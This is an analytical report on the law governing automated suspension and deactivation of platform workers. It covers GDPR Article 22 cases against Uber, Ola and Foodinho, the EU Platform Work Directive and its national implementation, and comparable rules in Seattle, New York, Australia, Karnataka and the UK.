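In April 2023 the appeal court reversed the finding on permanent closures for three of the four drivers, because Uber had not shown that the review was more than symbolic. After this ruling, written procedures are a weak defence without case records. To show that a person really decided, a platform would need to record what the reviewer saw, whether the driver had a chance to answer, and why the reviewer agreed with the flag. By later that year, Uber had accumulated more than half a million euros in daily penalties because it had not given two of the drivers the explanation the court had ordered.

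The 2021 Ola ruling concerned software that deducted money from drivers' earnings when it classified a trip as invalid, without a person checking first. The district court found that this was a solely automated decision with a serious effect, because it changed what drivers were entitled to under their agreement with Ola. The court ordered Ola to disclose the main criteria and their role in the decisions. In 2023 the appeal court also counted Ola's fraud-probability scores and the earnings profiles it used to allocate trips as decisions of this kind.

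The drivers in the Ola case had asked for information, and the court ordered disclosure. It did not have to decide whether Ola could rely on the contract exception, so the judgment does not establish that a person must approve every deduction in advance.

### Italy's decisions against Foodinho

The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, has twice fined Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo. The first fine, in June 2021, was €2.6 million, in a case concerning about 19,000 couriers. Foodinho gave each courier an "excellence" score based on customer and restaurant feedback and on work during busy hours. Couriers with higher scores could book shifts earlier, so a low score could leave a courier with little work even though their account stayed open.

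The Garante found that Foodinho had not explained the system properly, had not ensured that its results were accurate and fair, and had given couriers no way to obtain human intervention or contest a decision. The last failure breached Article 22(3), which applies to companies that rely on a contract or consent. The Garante therefore required better safeguards around the automated system, but did not require a person to approve each score before it took effect.

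The second case followed the death of Sebastian Galassi, a 26-year-old courier killed in a road accident while making a delivery in Florence in October 2022. The company then sent him a standard message saying it had deactivated his account for breaching the terms and conditions. The Garante investigated on its own initiative, and in November 2024 it fined Foodinho €5 million over the data of more than 35,000 couriers. It again found that the company lacked proper means for couriers to reach a person and contest automated decisions. It also banned the company from using facial recognition to verify couriers' identity and ordered it to rewrite its messages about blocked accounts. Anyone who had read Galassi's file before the message was sent would presumably have stopped it. The safeguards in paragraph 3 would not have prevented the message, because they depend on a request from the person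 affected.

### The Dutch fine against Uber

The largest penalty under Article 22 so far began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the French regulator, CNIL, on behalf of 171 Uber drivers. It added to the complaint in 2021. The case also covered the information Uber gave drivers and the transfer of their data outside the EU, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, and it consulted CNIL on the draft decision.

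The Dutch authority dealt with the complaint in stages. It fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in July 2024 for the data transfers. In a decision dated 17 August 2026 and published four days later, it fined Uber B.V. and its American parent €824,990,000 over automated decisions.

From 2018 to 2022, Uber's software monitored how people drove and what customers thought of them, and it blocked accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Suspected fraud led to temporary blocks. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* gives the examples of taking needless detours to raise a fare and accepting trips without meaning to complete them. Low ratings also led to temporary blocks, which became permanent if the ratings stayed low. The authority found that no person had taken part in any of these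 decisions.

The Dutch data protection authority concluded that Uber had breached two articles of the GDPR. Uber had made solely automated decisions that Article 22 prohibits, and it had not told drivers enough about them, as Article 13 requires. Under Article 13, a company must tell people when it collects their data that it makes such decisions, roughly how they work and what they may lead to. Uber has since stopped the violations, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators.

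The authority's position on temporary blocks conflicts with the one the Amsterdam district court took in 2021. The court found no lasting effect, whereas the authority considered the effect while a block is in force, when a driver cannot take trips and so earns nothing from them. The authority's view is more convincing for people who live from week to week, but it leaves open whether a ten-minute block would also count. The two findings on permanent closures are easier to reconcile. The court considered cases in which Uber's staff took part in closing accounts for fraud, whereas the authority found that accounts were permanently closed automatically for low ratings.

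Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being". That would rule out relying on appeals alone. It also means the authority did not regard these blocks as covered by the contract exception, which would have allowed Uber to act first and provide human review afterwards.

#### How the authority set the amount

The GDPR caps fines for breaches of this kind at 4% of a company's worldwide turnover in the year before the decision, so the authority used Uber's turnover for 2025, about €44.5 billion, even though the conduct ended in 2022. PPC Land calculates that the maximum fine was roughly €1.78 billion and that Uber's fine was about 46% of that, or 1.85% of turnover. The authority has not said how much of the fine relates to each breach or how many drivers were affected in total.

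#### Uber's reply and the appeal

Uber called the decision wrong and the fine disproportionate. It told Sterling that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it did not close those accounts permanently without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivation at all. The last claim contradicts the authority's finding on low ratings, so the appeal may depend partly on Uber's records of those cases.

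The company also argued that few drivers were affected, and said it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one of the two grounds in one of the five years. It leaves out drivers the software temporarily blocked on suspicion of fraud, probably a much larger group. A court could still reasonably reduce the fine if the number of serious cases turns out to be small.

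Uber has appealed, and no court had made a final ruling when the EDPB published its summary on 8 October 2026. Uber is also contesting the fines of 2023 and 2024. Large GDPR fines are often reduced or annulled on appeal. An analysis that PPC Land cites found in May 2026 that nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the regulation had been annulled or was under challenge. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation. Fines go to the state, so the drivers would need such a claim to recover any lost earnings.

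### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Instead of opening with a right "not to be subject to" solely automated decisions, the article would state that a company "may" make them only under the listed conditions. The new wording would probably have little effect by itself, because the Court of Justice already treats the article as a prohibition with exceptions.

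The Commission's proposed addition to the contract exception would have a larger effect. It would allow a solely automated decision to count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise". A regulator could no longer argue, as it can now, that automation was unnecessary because an employee could have made the same decision. A platform that met the other conditions could suspend an account first and involve a human on request.

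PPC Land observes that the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under such a text. This is true of the central finding, but Uber would not necessarily have won. It would still have had to show that blocking drivers served the performance of their contracts, and to give drivers the safeguards that come with the exception. The finding on information would have changed little.

#### From removal to a softer version

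The first compromise text from the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate their position on EU laws, is dated 20 February (*Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII*, 2026). The draft no longer included the proposal to weaken Article 22, according to *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. EDRi welcomed this but still wanted lawmakers to reject the whole package.

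A milder version of the change returned in April. *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from the Council of the EU, says several governments had asked for a compromise. The compromise kept the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and left the three exceptions unchanged. It moved the Commission's point about contracts to recital 38, in the preamble. Under that recital, a company relying on the contract exception would not have to show that only software could have made the decision.

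The Council of the EU's full draft of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), follows this approach. It also keeps the safeguards of human intervention, a chance to reply and a way to contest the decision. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles. A judge could therefore read "necessary" in light of recital 38 and still find that a particular suspension did not need to be automated. Platforms would have a stronger argument for automating than they have now, but a weaker one than under the Commission's text.

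Ambassadors failed to agree on the package on 7 October 2026 but adopted a negotiating mandate on 21 October (Rijo 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*), but the German objections that Rudl describes concern cookies and the lack of an impact assessment. Public discussion of the mandate has centred on cookies, AI training and the definition of personal data. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* covers the mandate's main GDPR changes without mentioning Article 22. The May draft therefore indicates the governments' thinking on automated decisions, but it may not match the wording they adopted five months later.

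#### The arguments for and against

The best argument for the change is that the contract exception would almost never apply under a strict reading. That reading rules out the exception whenever a person could make the decision instead, and with enough time and staff, a person could in theory make nearly any decision that software makes. The Commission also wants companies to know in advance what they may automate, which is hard when the answer depends on how a regulator later interprets "necessary".

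Supporters of reform are unhappy with the Council's version. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complains that governments are shortening the law itself and lengthening its preamble, which leaves more to the regulators whose strict readings prompted the reform. The treatment of Article 22 in April and May fits that description. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish business confederation, similarly complains in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council is backing away from simplification.

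Opponents regard Article 22 as one of the GDPR's main protections against harmful automation. *Tech & Rights*, from the European civil liberties group Liberties, points to the Dutch welfare scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud. That was a government failure involving human officials, so it is an imperfect guide to platforms. A more relevant study, by the European Trade Union Institute, concludes that the omnibus would weaken workers' data protection rights, according to a summary on Netzpolitik's *Digitaler Omnibus* page. Uber drivers have used their right of access to data to defend themselves, and a driver who cannot see the file will find it harder to show that no human read it.

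The disagreement over Article 22 depends largely on how well later review works. An innocent driver would lose little by being suspended first if platforms answered every request within hours and paid for lost earnings. In the surveys from Texas and California, however, many deactivated workers could not work out how to appeal. A compromise could limit the contract exception to cases with fast human review, for example by allowing an automated block only if a person reviews it within a day or two. The May draft contains no such deadline.

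#### Where Parliament stands

The European Parliament has no position yet, and negotiations with the Council cannot begin until it adopts one. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Rijo reports that the privacy group noyb counted 248 amendments from the centre-right EPP group that noyb considers harmful to privacy. In early October, Netzpolitik described the camps in Parliament as far apart, and Rudl expects a position in February 2027. According to a June note from the Council of the EU, *Proposal for a REGULATION OF THE EUROPEAN PARLIAMENT AND OF THE COUNCIL* (2026), national leaders had asked for agreement on all pending simplification packages by the end of 2026. The omnibus is set to miss that date.

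The present Article 22 applies until a new text becomes law. Even a looser version would not let platforms throughout the EU use software to suspend workers, because the Platform Work Directive separately requires a human to make those decisions. That rule does not cover customers and self-employed sellers unless they also work through the platform, so a wider contract exception would reduce their protection more than workers'.

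## What does the EU Platform Work Directive require, and where is it in force?

The Platform Work Directive is stricter about suspensions than Article 22 of the GDPR. It requires a human to decide on them even where the GDPR would let software act first because of a contract or the worker's consent. But unlike the GDPR, which binds companies directly, a directive requires governments to change their own laws. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to do so, and most missed the deadline.

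### Which workers and systems the directive covers

The European Union's directive applies to platforms that organise paid work in the EU, wherever the company is based. Its rules on algorithms protect self-employed people as well as employees. Workers hired through a subcontractor must get the same protection as those who deal with the platform directly. The directive does not cover services whose main purpose is sharing or renting out assets, or sites where private individuals resell goods.

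Article 2 of the directive defines automated decision-making systems as those used "to take or support" decisions that significantly affect workers. In the Amsterdam case, drivers relying on Article 22 of the GDPR had to contest whether Uber's risk team had really made the decisions. Under the directive, the fraud software would count whether it made the decisions or only supported them, so a driver could demand reasons and a review without settling that question first.

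Under Article 9, platforms must tell workers in writing, by the first working day, which main parameters their systems use, how much weight each one has, and the grounds for suspending accounts or refusing payment. For example, a driver would learn that paid cancellations count towards a fraud flag, but perhaps not how many trigger one.

### What must happen before a suspension

Article 10(5) requires a human being to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's contract or account, or "any other decision of equivalent detriment". The article has no exception for fraud and sets no minimum duration. Even a one-hour block restricts the account, so the Dutch dispute over whether temporary blocks are serious enough for Article 22 of the GDPR should matter less here.

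The article does not specify how the person should decide, require them to contact the worker first, or give the worker a period of notice. Under Article 10(2), the staff who oversee the systems and evaluate their effects must have the competence, training and authority to do so, including the power to override automated decisions. The platform may not dismiss or discipline them for using that power. But the article does not expressly apply these standards to whoever decides on an individual account, so a platform could argue that one click by any employee is enough. A court would probably disagree, since the Amsterdam appeal court has already rejected symbolic review under the GDPR.

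At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate how individual decisions affect workers, including their equal treatment, and must involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. If it finds a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed workers' rights, the platform must prevent such decisions in future, if necessary by changing the system or switching it off. The representatives receive the results, and workers and authorities can ask for them.

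These evaluations could supply the error rates missing from the public evidence. But the directive does not require platforms to examine a random sample of suspensions or publish their findings, so much depends on what the representatives ask for. A faulty rule could also suspend people for nearly two years before an evaluation is due, unless routine oversight detects it sooner.

### What workers can demand afterwards

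Article 11 gives workers the right to a spoken or written explanation of any decision that an automated system makes or supports. The platform must provide it without undue delay and name a contact person with the training and authority to discuss the facts. For the more serious decisions, including account suspensions and refusals to pay, the platform must also give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect, so a driver might not receive them before a suspension begins.

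The worker or their representative can then request a review. The platform must send a reasoned written reply within two weeks of receiving the request. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making the decision.

The deadline for correcting a decision can pass before the deadline for answering a request to review it. If a platform wrongly suspends a courier on 1 March and the courier requests a review on 10 March, the reply is due by 24 March, but the correction was due by 15 March. A platform that waits for requests and then takes the full two weeks to answer will correct its mistakes too late unless the worker requests a review on the day of the decision. The safest course is to check decisions properly before they take effect.

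If a correction is impossible, the platform must offer adequate compensation. Platforms may argue that reopening an account is a full correction and that they owe nothing for the weeks it was closed. Workers can answer that Article 18 separately requires governments to provide a right to redress, including compensation for the damage. They may still have to go to a court or a dispute body to get the money.

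### Why pay decisions get weaker protection

Article 10(5) does not mention pay, so software can make most pay decisions without a person checking them first. If it lowers the rate for a courier's next delivery, the courier can ask for an explanation and a review. If it refuses to pay for a finished delivery, the courier must also receive written reasons that day, but the payment may already have been withheld by then.

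The words "equivalent detriment" might bring the worst cases under the human-decision rule. Losing a month's earnings can hurt a worker more than a two-day suspension. But Article 11 lists refusals to pay separately from account decisions, which suggests that lawmakers did not regard every refusal as equivalent to a suspension. A score that shuts a courier out of nearly all shifts is a stronger candidate because, like a suspension, it takes away access to work. Courts will have to decide which decisions the rule covers.

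The large number of pay decisions explains part of the difference, but it justifies letting software set rates more than it justifies letting software impose penalties. The directive leaves workers' other rights under EU law intact, so they can still use Article 22 of the GDPR to challenge an automated deduction, as the drivers did in the Ola case.

| | Article 22 of the GDPR | Platform Work Directive |
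|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Any individual, including customers and sole traders | People who work through a platform in the EU, whether employed or self-employed |
| Which decisions | Solely automated decisions with a legal or similarly serious effect | For the human-decision rule, account restrictions, suspensions and closures, and anything equally harmful; for explanation and review, decisions that software takes or supports |
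| When the human acts | Beforehand, unless an exception applies; under the contract and consent exceptions, on request afterwards | Beforehand for accounts; on request afterwards for most pay decisions |
| Time limit for a reply | One month, or three in complex cases | Two weeks |

### The exclusion of business users

Article 11 does not apply to workers who are also "business users" under a 2019 EU regulation on online intermediaries. These are people and companies that offer goods or services to consumers through an intermediary as part of their trade. A self-employed electrician who finds customers through an app could be one. The exclusion probably exists because the 2019 regulation has its own rules on giving reasons and handling complaints.

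The electrician loses the directive's right to a reply within two weeks and its deadline for corrections, but keeps the right to have a human decide on a suspension, because the exclusion does not cover Article 10. Some platforms may be tempted to label their self-employed couriers business users. A ride-hailing company like Uber would find this difficult, because the Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that Uber provided a transport service and was not merely an online intermediary.

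### Which countries have adopted it

Only four of the 27 member states met the deadline, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. Haász (2026), who relayed the count on the Hungarian news site 444, names them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Lithuania is the least certain because Simet and Bacciarelli listed only the other three on 1 December, though it may have finished in the last days before the deadline. In The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026), the European Commission urges governments on deadline day to adopt the rules "swiftly, fully and effectively" but does not list those that have done so.

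Of the other countries, about ten have finished consultations or published work plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia already comply with parts of the directive, according to Haász. France is drafting a law, but its labour minister said in advance that it would be late. Interia's *Minął unijny termin. Polsce grożą dotkliwe kary* (2026), an opinion piece, criticises the Polish government for missing the deadline. Simet and Bacciarelli count eight countries that had not published a draft, including Denmark and Germany. Bronowicka and Kocher's *Employees without Employers* (2026) explains that the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, had pressed the federal government for a bill.

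The Court of Justice can fine governments that are late, but this can take years. It fined Germany €34 million over a directive protecting whistle-blowers in 2025, more than three years after the deadline. Unions also worry about what the late laws will contain. According to Stawiska, they warn that some countries plan to weaken existing labour law. Under Article 26, the directive is not a valid ground for reducing workers' general level of protection.

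### How Italy and Estonia word the human-decision rule

Italy's government sent a draft decree to parliament in July 2026, and Camera dei Deputati's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante recepimento della direttiva (UE) 2024/2831* (2026) gives the text. Under the draft, only a human being may suspend or end a worker's contract, close an account or take an equally harmful measure. A decision that breaks this rule would be void, a consequence the directive itself does not specify. This could help workers more than a fine would, because a worker could argue that the account was never validly closed.

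The draft named account closures but not account suspensions, so a suspended worker would have had to rely on the wording on contracts or equal harm. The final version appears clearer. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Su accesso e continuità del rapporto non può decidere l'algoritmo* summarises it as requiring a person to take any step that limits or closes an account.

The final decree, number 208/2026, took effect on 2 December. Sky TG24's *Direttiva Rider, dalla subordinazione all'algoritmo* (2026) reports that automated deactivations, its term for both closures and short blocks, are still void, with one exception. Software may block an account for up to 72 hours for security reasons, such as preventing fraud or stopping unauthorised access. The July draft's article on human oversight had no such exception.

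It is doubtful whether the exception complies with the directive, which lets countries strengthen its protections but not weaken them. The exception is easiest to justify when a thief has taken over an account, because a quick block protects the worker's earnings. It is much harder to justify when the software suspects the worker, who may lose three days' income before anyone reviews the case. With the limit, platforms at least know in advance how long an automatic block may last.

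Fines under the decree range from €3,000 to €10,000, and can reach €60,000 if a breach involves at least 50 workers and affects matters such as pay or dismissal. A large platform could easily afford these fines, but Article 24 of the directive allows larger ones. It puts data protection authorities in charge of enforcing the rules on algorithms as far as they concern data protection, and applies the GDPR's upper limit for fines.

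The Italian draft also clarifies the rule on selfie checks. The directive prohibits platforms from establishing a worker's identity by comparing their biometric data with stored data "of natural persons in a database". Read literally, this might include the worker's own profile photo. The Italian draft refers to the data of *other* people, so a platform could still compare a courier's selfie with that courier's photo. A human would have to decide on any suspension that followed a mismatch, unless the 72-hour exception applied.

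Estonia's draft prohibited algorithms from making "significant decisions related to account use", in the words of ERR News' *Wolt wants parts of new platform work legislation dropped*. If the passed law keeps the word "significant", platforms could argue that a short block is too minor to require a human decision, whereas the directive covers any decision to restrict an account. The ministry wanted to do no more than the directive requires, according to ERR News' *Bolt*. Slovakia and Lithuania have to meet the same minimum, but the press counts that name them do not give the wording of their laws.

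### What a worker in a late country can claim

If an app in Germany automatically suspends a courier on 5 December 2026, the courier cannot sue the platform for breaching Article 10(5), however clear the article is. The Court of Justice held in *Faccini Dori* (1994) that a directive cannot by itself impose obligations on a private party. For the same reason, the courier cannot insist on the two-week review unless German law or the contract provides one.

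The courier can still rely on the GDPR, including the right to see the data behind the suspension and the protection of Article 22. A courier who is legally an employee can also use national rules on dismissal. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows, which could help the courier if a statute requires "fair" treatment without defining it. But the courts cannot use the directive to contradict the statute.

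The courier could also sue the state. Under the *Francovich* judgment of 1991, people can claim compensation for losses caused by a government's failure to implement a directive that was meant to give them rights. The courier would have to prove that the failure caused the loss, which could be difficult because the government could argue that a human reviewer would have suspended the account anyway.

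### The AI Act's overlapping duties

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, treats many systems for managing workers as high-risk, including those that influence dismissals, evaluate performance or allocate tasks according to a person's behaviour. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can understand the output, override it and stop the system. Companies that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

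These duties are not yet in force for employment systems. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation of 8 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. Orlando and Zampone (2026) identify it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 in *Rubrica di aggiornamento dell'OGID*.

Even after that date, the AI Act will not replace the directive's rule on suspensions. The Act requires that a person be able to intervene, but not that a person make each decision. It also leaves out some simple software. A rule written by staff, such as one that flags drivers whose ratio of paid cancellations exceeds a fixed limit, may not count as AI, but the directive covers it.

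Under Italy's July draft, a platform using high-risk AI systems would have met the directive's staffing duties by adopting the oversight measures in Article 14 of the AI Act. This could weaken oversight, because Article 14 is mainly about how a system is designed, while the directive requires enough trained people to oversee it in practice. A platform could have a well-designed override function but too few staff to use it when couriers are suspended.

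### The platforms' objections and the unions' demands

Wolt, a food delivery company, asked Estonia to lift the duties on algorithmic management wherever they would undermine fraud prevention or reveal trade secrets, including how it sets prices. The Estonian Employers' Confederation also wanted exceptions, arguing that algorithmic management helps prevent fraud. They have a point about stolen accounts, where delay helps the thief. But suspected fraud is also among the main reasons for automatic blocks, so Wolt's exception could remove human decisions from many of the cases that most need them. Italy's 72-hour limit addresses the same problem more narrowly. As for trade secrets, the directive lets courts order platforms to disclose confidential evidence while protecting it from wider release.

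On safety, Wolt objected more to the limits on personal data than to the requirement for human decisions. It said data on workers' emotional state, private communications and time off work was essential to protect customers and workers, and asked for an exception for preventing crime. Requiring a human to make the decision need not delay an urgent suspension. The directive does not require an investigation first, so an employee on duty can suspend a driver within minutes of a report of drunk driving and investigate afterwards.

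That does mean paying staff to be available at all hours. ERR News reports that Wolt also opposed "continuous" oversight and preferred checks at set intervals. The directive does not use the word "continuous", so Wolt was right that the draft went further than the directive here. For permanent removals, the cost seems manageable. Uber reported 126 removals for low ratings in Europe in 2021. At an hour per case, one employee could review them all in about 16 working days. There is no public figure for how many temporary blocks would need the same review. Bolt, a rival of Uber, expected the Estonian law to change little for it.

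In ERR News' account, the Estonian Trade Union Confederation asked for a stronger law but did not directly answer the fraud argument. It objected that the draft's duty to inform workers about automated systems covered only people with employment contracts. The directive supports this objection, because Article 9 covers everyone who performs platform work. The confederation's chair, Kaia Vask, also wanted workers to be able to claim against both the platform and any intermediary, whatever the two companies had agreed, and pointed out that the draft specified no penalties.

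## What must platforms do before cutting off a worker outside the EU?

Seattle, New York City, Australia and the Indian state of Karnataka have no close equivalent to the EU's rule that a human must decide on a suspension. Their laws regulate the steps around the decision: advance notice, a stated reason, an investigation or a hearing before an outside tribunal. The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 of the GDPR but has since loosened it. Of the laws now in force in these places, only Karnataka's requires a platform to keep a worker's account open while it suspects the worker of fraud.

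### Seattle's fourteen days

Seattle's deactivation ordinance took effect on 1 January 2025. It protects couriers and other workers who take jobs through large apps, but not rideshare drivers. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance* page uses "deactivation" for temporary and permanent blocks alike, so a one-day suspension counts. In most cases the company must take these steps:

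1. Give workers a written policy on what can lead to deactivation. Its rules must be reasonably related to safe and efficient operations.
2. Investigate the alleged violation and let the worker take part. A fact sheet from the Seattle Office of Labor Standards says the company must be able to show that a violation is more likely than not.
3. Give the worker 14 days' notice and the records it relied on.
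4. Answer a challenge within 14 days, unless there are extraordinary circumstances. The worker has 90 days from the notice to bring one, and can sue once the company answers or the 14 days run out.

First, a company may not deactivate a worker solely because of a score calculated from customer ratings. Such scores were one of the grounds for Uber's automatic blocks in Europe.

In cases of "egregious misconduct", however, the company may block the account at once and has 14 days to complete its investigation. The term covers physical danger, harassment, and intentional economic harm to a customer, a third party or the company. Most fraud would count as economic harm, so the company can skip the notice in many of the cases where software is most likely to act first.

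Until 31 May 2027, the city can enforce only parts of the procedure. *What Deactivation Rights can the Office of Labor Standards enforce?*, a leaflet from the same office, lists the 14-day limit on investigations among the rules it can enforce now, and the duty to investigate fairly and objectively among those it cannot enforce yet. Workers can sue over the reason for a deactivation themselves, but a lawsuit over a few weeks of courier earnings could easily cost more than it recovers.

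The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge* (2026) reports that 249 workers had sought information since January 2025. The office had helped more than 30 of them return to work and had made companies redo the process more than 20 times. These figures cannot show whether mistakes have become rarer without the total number of deactivations. The aggregated data that companies have had to send the city every quarter since July 2025 could supply that total, but there appears to be no public evaluation yet.

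Uber and the grocery delivery company Instacart sued Seattle in 2024. They argued that making them write and share a deactivation policy compelled speech, violating the First Amendment to the US Constitution, and that the required standard was too vague. In *Uber Technologies, Inc. v. City of Seattle* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeal court, refused to block the ordinance while the case continues. The majority held that the ordinance regulates conduct (the unwarranted closing of accounts) and affects speech only incidentally. Judge Mark Bennett, who dissented in part, thought the ordinance made companies publish opinions about how to balance safety against efficiency, and wanted the lower court to look again. All three judges rejected the vagueness argument. According to Morse's *Seattle Fights Uber, Instacart Bid To Undo 9th Circ. Gig Ruling* (2026), the companies asked the court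 to reconsider, and Seattle opposed the request in June.

### Two New York laws that protect nobody yet

New York City's council has passed one law for rideshare drivers and another for couriers. According to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 276* (2024), the rideshare law would require Uber and Lyft to have just cause or a genuine economic reason to deactivate a driver, unless another law required the deactivation. They would also have to give notice, except in cases of fraud, account sharing or egregious misconduct such as violence. A city department could investigate, and a wrongly removed driver would be entitled to reinstatement and back pay.

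The law was due to take effect on 28 July 2026, according to Documented's *City Council Passes New Taxi Worker, Security Worker, and Street Vendor Safeguards*, but a federal judge blocked it that month. The companies said it would force them to keep dangerous drivers, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Lyft, Uber sue New York City to block driver retention law* (2026). This argument is weak for violence and sexual assault, because the law allows immediate removal in those cases. It is stronger if "egregious misconduct" turns out not to cover reckless driving. Unions have asked a federal appeals court to lift the block, according to Law360's *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law*.

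The couriers' law, Local Law 34, is due to take effect in January 2027. It requires platforms to give a reason, give 120 days' notice before a permanent removal, try lesser penalties first and offer an independent appeal. Uber, Instacart and Amazon sued on 28 October to stop it (Lebowitz, 2026, *Mamdani Administration Battling Yet Another Suit By Delivery Apps Fighting Worker Protections*). Uber argues that explaining a fraud finding would teach couriers how to evade detection. Instacart argues that even limited detail could identify the customer who complained. Both risks are plausible, but Seattle has required companies to hand over records since January 2025, so Uber and Instacart should by now be able to show whether fraud or retaliation increased there.

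In the lawsuit, Instacart said it had deactivated about 5% of its New York workers in the past year, or roughly 600 people. Lebowitz puts Amazon's rate at 2.9%, or about 2,100 of its delivery drivers. Neither company said how many of these removals were mistakes.

### Australia's tribunal

In Australia, platform workers who are not employees can challenge an unfair deactivation at the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, under rules that began in August 2024. They must apply within 21 days and must have worked regularly on the platform for at least six months. The tribunal can order the company to reopen the account and restore lost pay.

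The Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code requires platforms to give a worker preliminary notice before deactivation, with enough information to respond and a chance to do so. Uber has lost cases over this requirement. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a commissioner found Uber's notices too vague. In one notice, Uber told a driver only of reports of "multiple instances of discrimination". The Fair Work Commission (2026) ordered Uber Eats to reopen the account of a courier named Khan and pay for lost work. Fair Work Mate, a website that summarises the tribunal's decisions, says the company had not told Khan enough about the complaints.

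The Code does not protect workers in every case. In the Al Hussein case, Uber argued that the driver's serious misconduct put the case outside the Code and that the tribunal therefore could not find the deactivation unfair. The Fair Work Commission (2025) still ordered reactivation and lost pay. Workers accused of serious misconduct won the same remedies in two other Fair Work Commission cases, *Shahid Mansoor v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025), which also involved Uber, and *Gopal Bandameeda v Amazon Commercial Services Pty Ltd* (2025). An Australian platform therefore takes a risk if it skips the notice because an accusation seems serious.

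Companies have won cases when they followed the Code. According to Fair Work Mate's *Application by the Applicant*, Uber sent a courier a preliminary notice on 22 October 2025 after three complaints about his driving and closed his account a week later. The tribunal dismissed his claim. Fair Work Mate reports that it also ruled for Uber against a driver whom two riders had accused of seeking payment outside the app. Another driver lost without a ruling on fairness. Uber had closed that account on 3 May 2026, five days before the driver would have completed six months on the platform, according to the dates in Fair Work Mate's summary.

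A successful claim can take months. Uber deactivated a driver named Hotak on 8 April 2025 and restored his access on 19 May, just before it had to respond to his claim. The Fair Work Commission still ordered his reactivation that September, in *Mohammad Shareef Hotak v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025). According to Mondaq, the order mattered because it required Uber to treat Hotak as having worked regularly throughout the gap, which Uber had not done when it voluntarily restored his access. In a later case, according to Fair Work Mate, the tribunal ordered Uber to pay a driver A$10,609.53 after the company argued that he had lost no income.

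These decisions cannot show how often workers succeed, because they leave out settled claims and workers who never applied. If the tribunal numbers its files in sequence, Mansoor's file number shows that workers filed at least 141 claims in 2025. That is few for a country where Uber, Amazon and others use many thousands of drivers and couriers, although it does not show how many had a good claim. No public evaluation seems to have measured whether the Code has reduced mistaken deactivations.

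### Karnataka's narrow exception

The Government of Karnataka's *The Karnataka Platform Based Gig Workers (Social Security and Welfare) Act, 2025* (2025) has the strictest notice rule. Before terminating a worker, a platform must give valid written reasons and 14 days' notice. It must also follow "the principles of natural justice", which generally means telling people the case against them and hearing their answer. The contract must list every ground for termination. The Act defines termination to include suspensions of any length, so a platform cannot avoid giving notice by calling a suspension temporary.

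Platforms can skip the notice only in cases of bodily harm, so a worker suspected of fraud can keep working for two weeks. This protects honest workers well, but it leaves a stolen account open to the thief unless the platform can secure it without blocking the worker.

A worker can take a grievance to a committee that the platform sets up. If the committee does not report within 14 days, or the worker is dissatisfied, the case goes to a state board. Another clause gives the committee 45 days to make its order, and the Act does not reconcile the two deadlines. The state issued detailed rules on 19 November 2025, according to JSA (2025), an Indian law firm.

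The fines are very small, at most 5,000 rupees (less than $60) for a platform's first breach and at most 100,000 rupees for later ones. There appear to be no public figures on how often the state has imposed them or how many workers have got their accounts back.

### The United Kingdom's looser Article 22

The UK kept the GDPR, including the prohibition in Article 22, when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. For most data, a platform can now rely on its own legitimate interests, such as preventing fraud, when software alone makes a decision with serious effects. Previously, it needed a contract, consent or a special law.

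The safeguards that the old article required after a decision still apply, including human intervention on request, and the platform must also tell the person about the decision. Symbolic review still doesn't count as human involvement, but the consequences of relying on it are lighter, because the platform now owes the worker safeguards, whereas previously it might have broken the law by making the decision at all.

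Stricter rules still apply to sensitive data, such as the biometric data in a selfie check. A platform can let software alone make decisions based on such data only if it has explicit consent, or if there is a substantial public interest combined with a contract or a law that permits the decision.

The change goes further than the European Commission's proposal, which would have kept the closed list of exceptions, so workers depend even more on how well later review works. British employment law protects few couriers from being cut off, because only employees can claim unfair dismissal and most couriers are self-employed. There seem to be no published figures on how many people have asked for human intervention under the new articles, or on what happened next.

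### A fraud flag on a Monday

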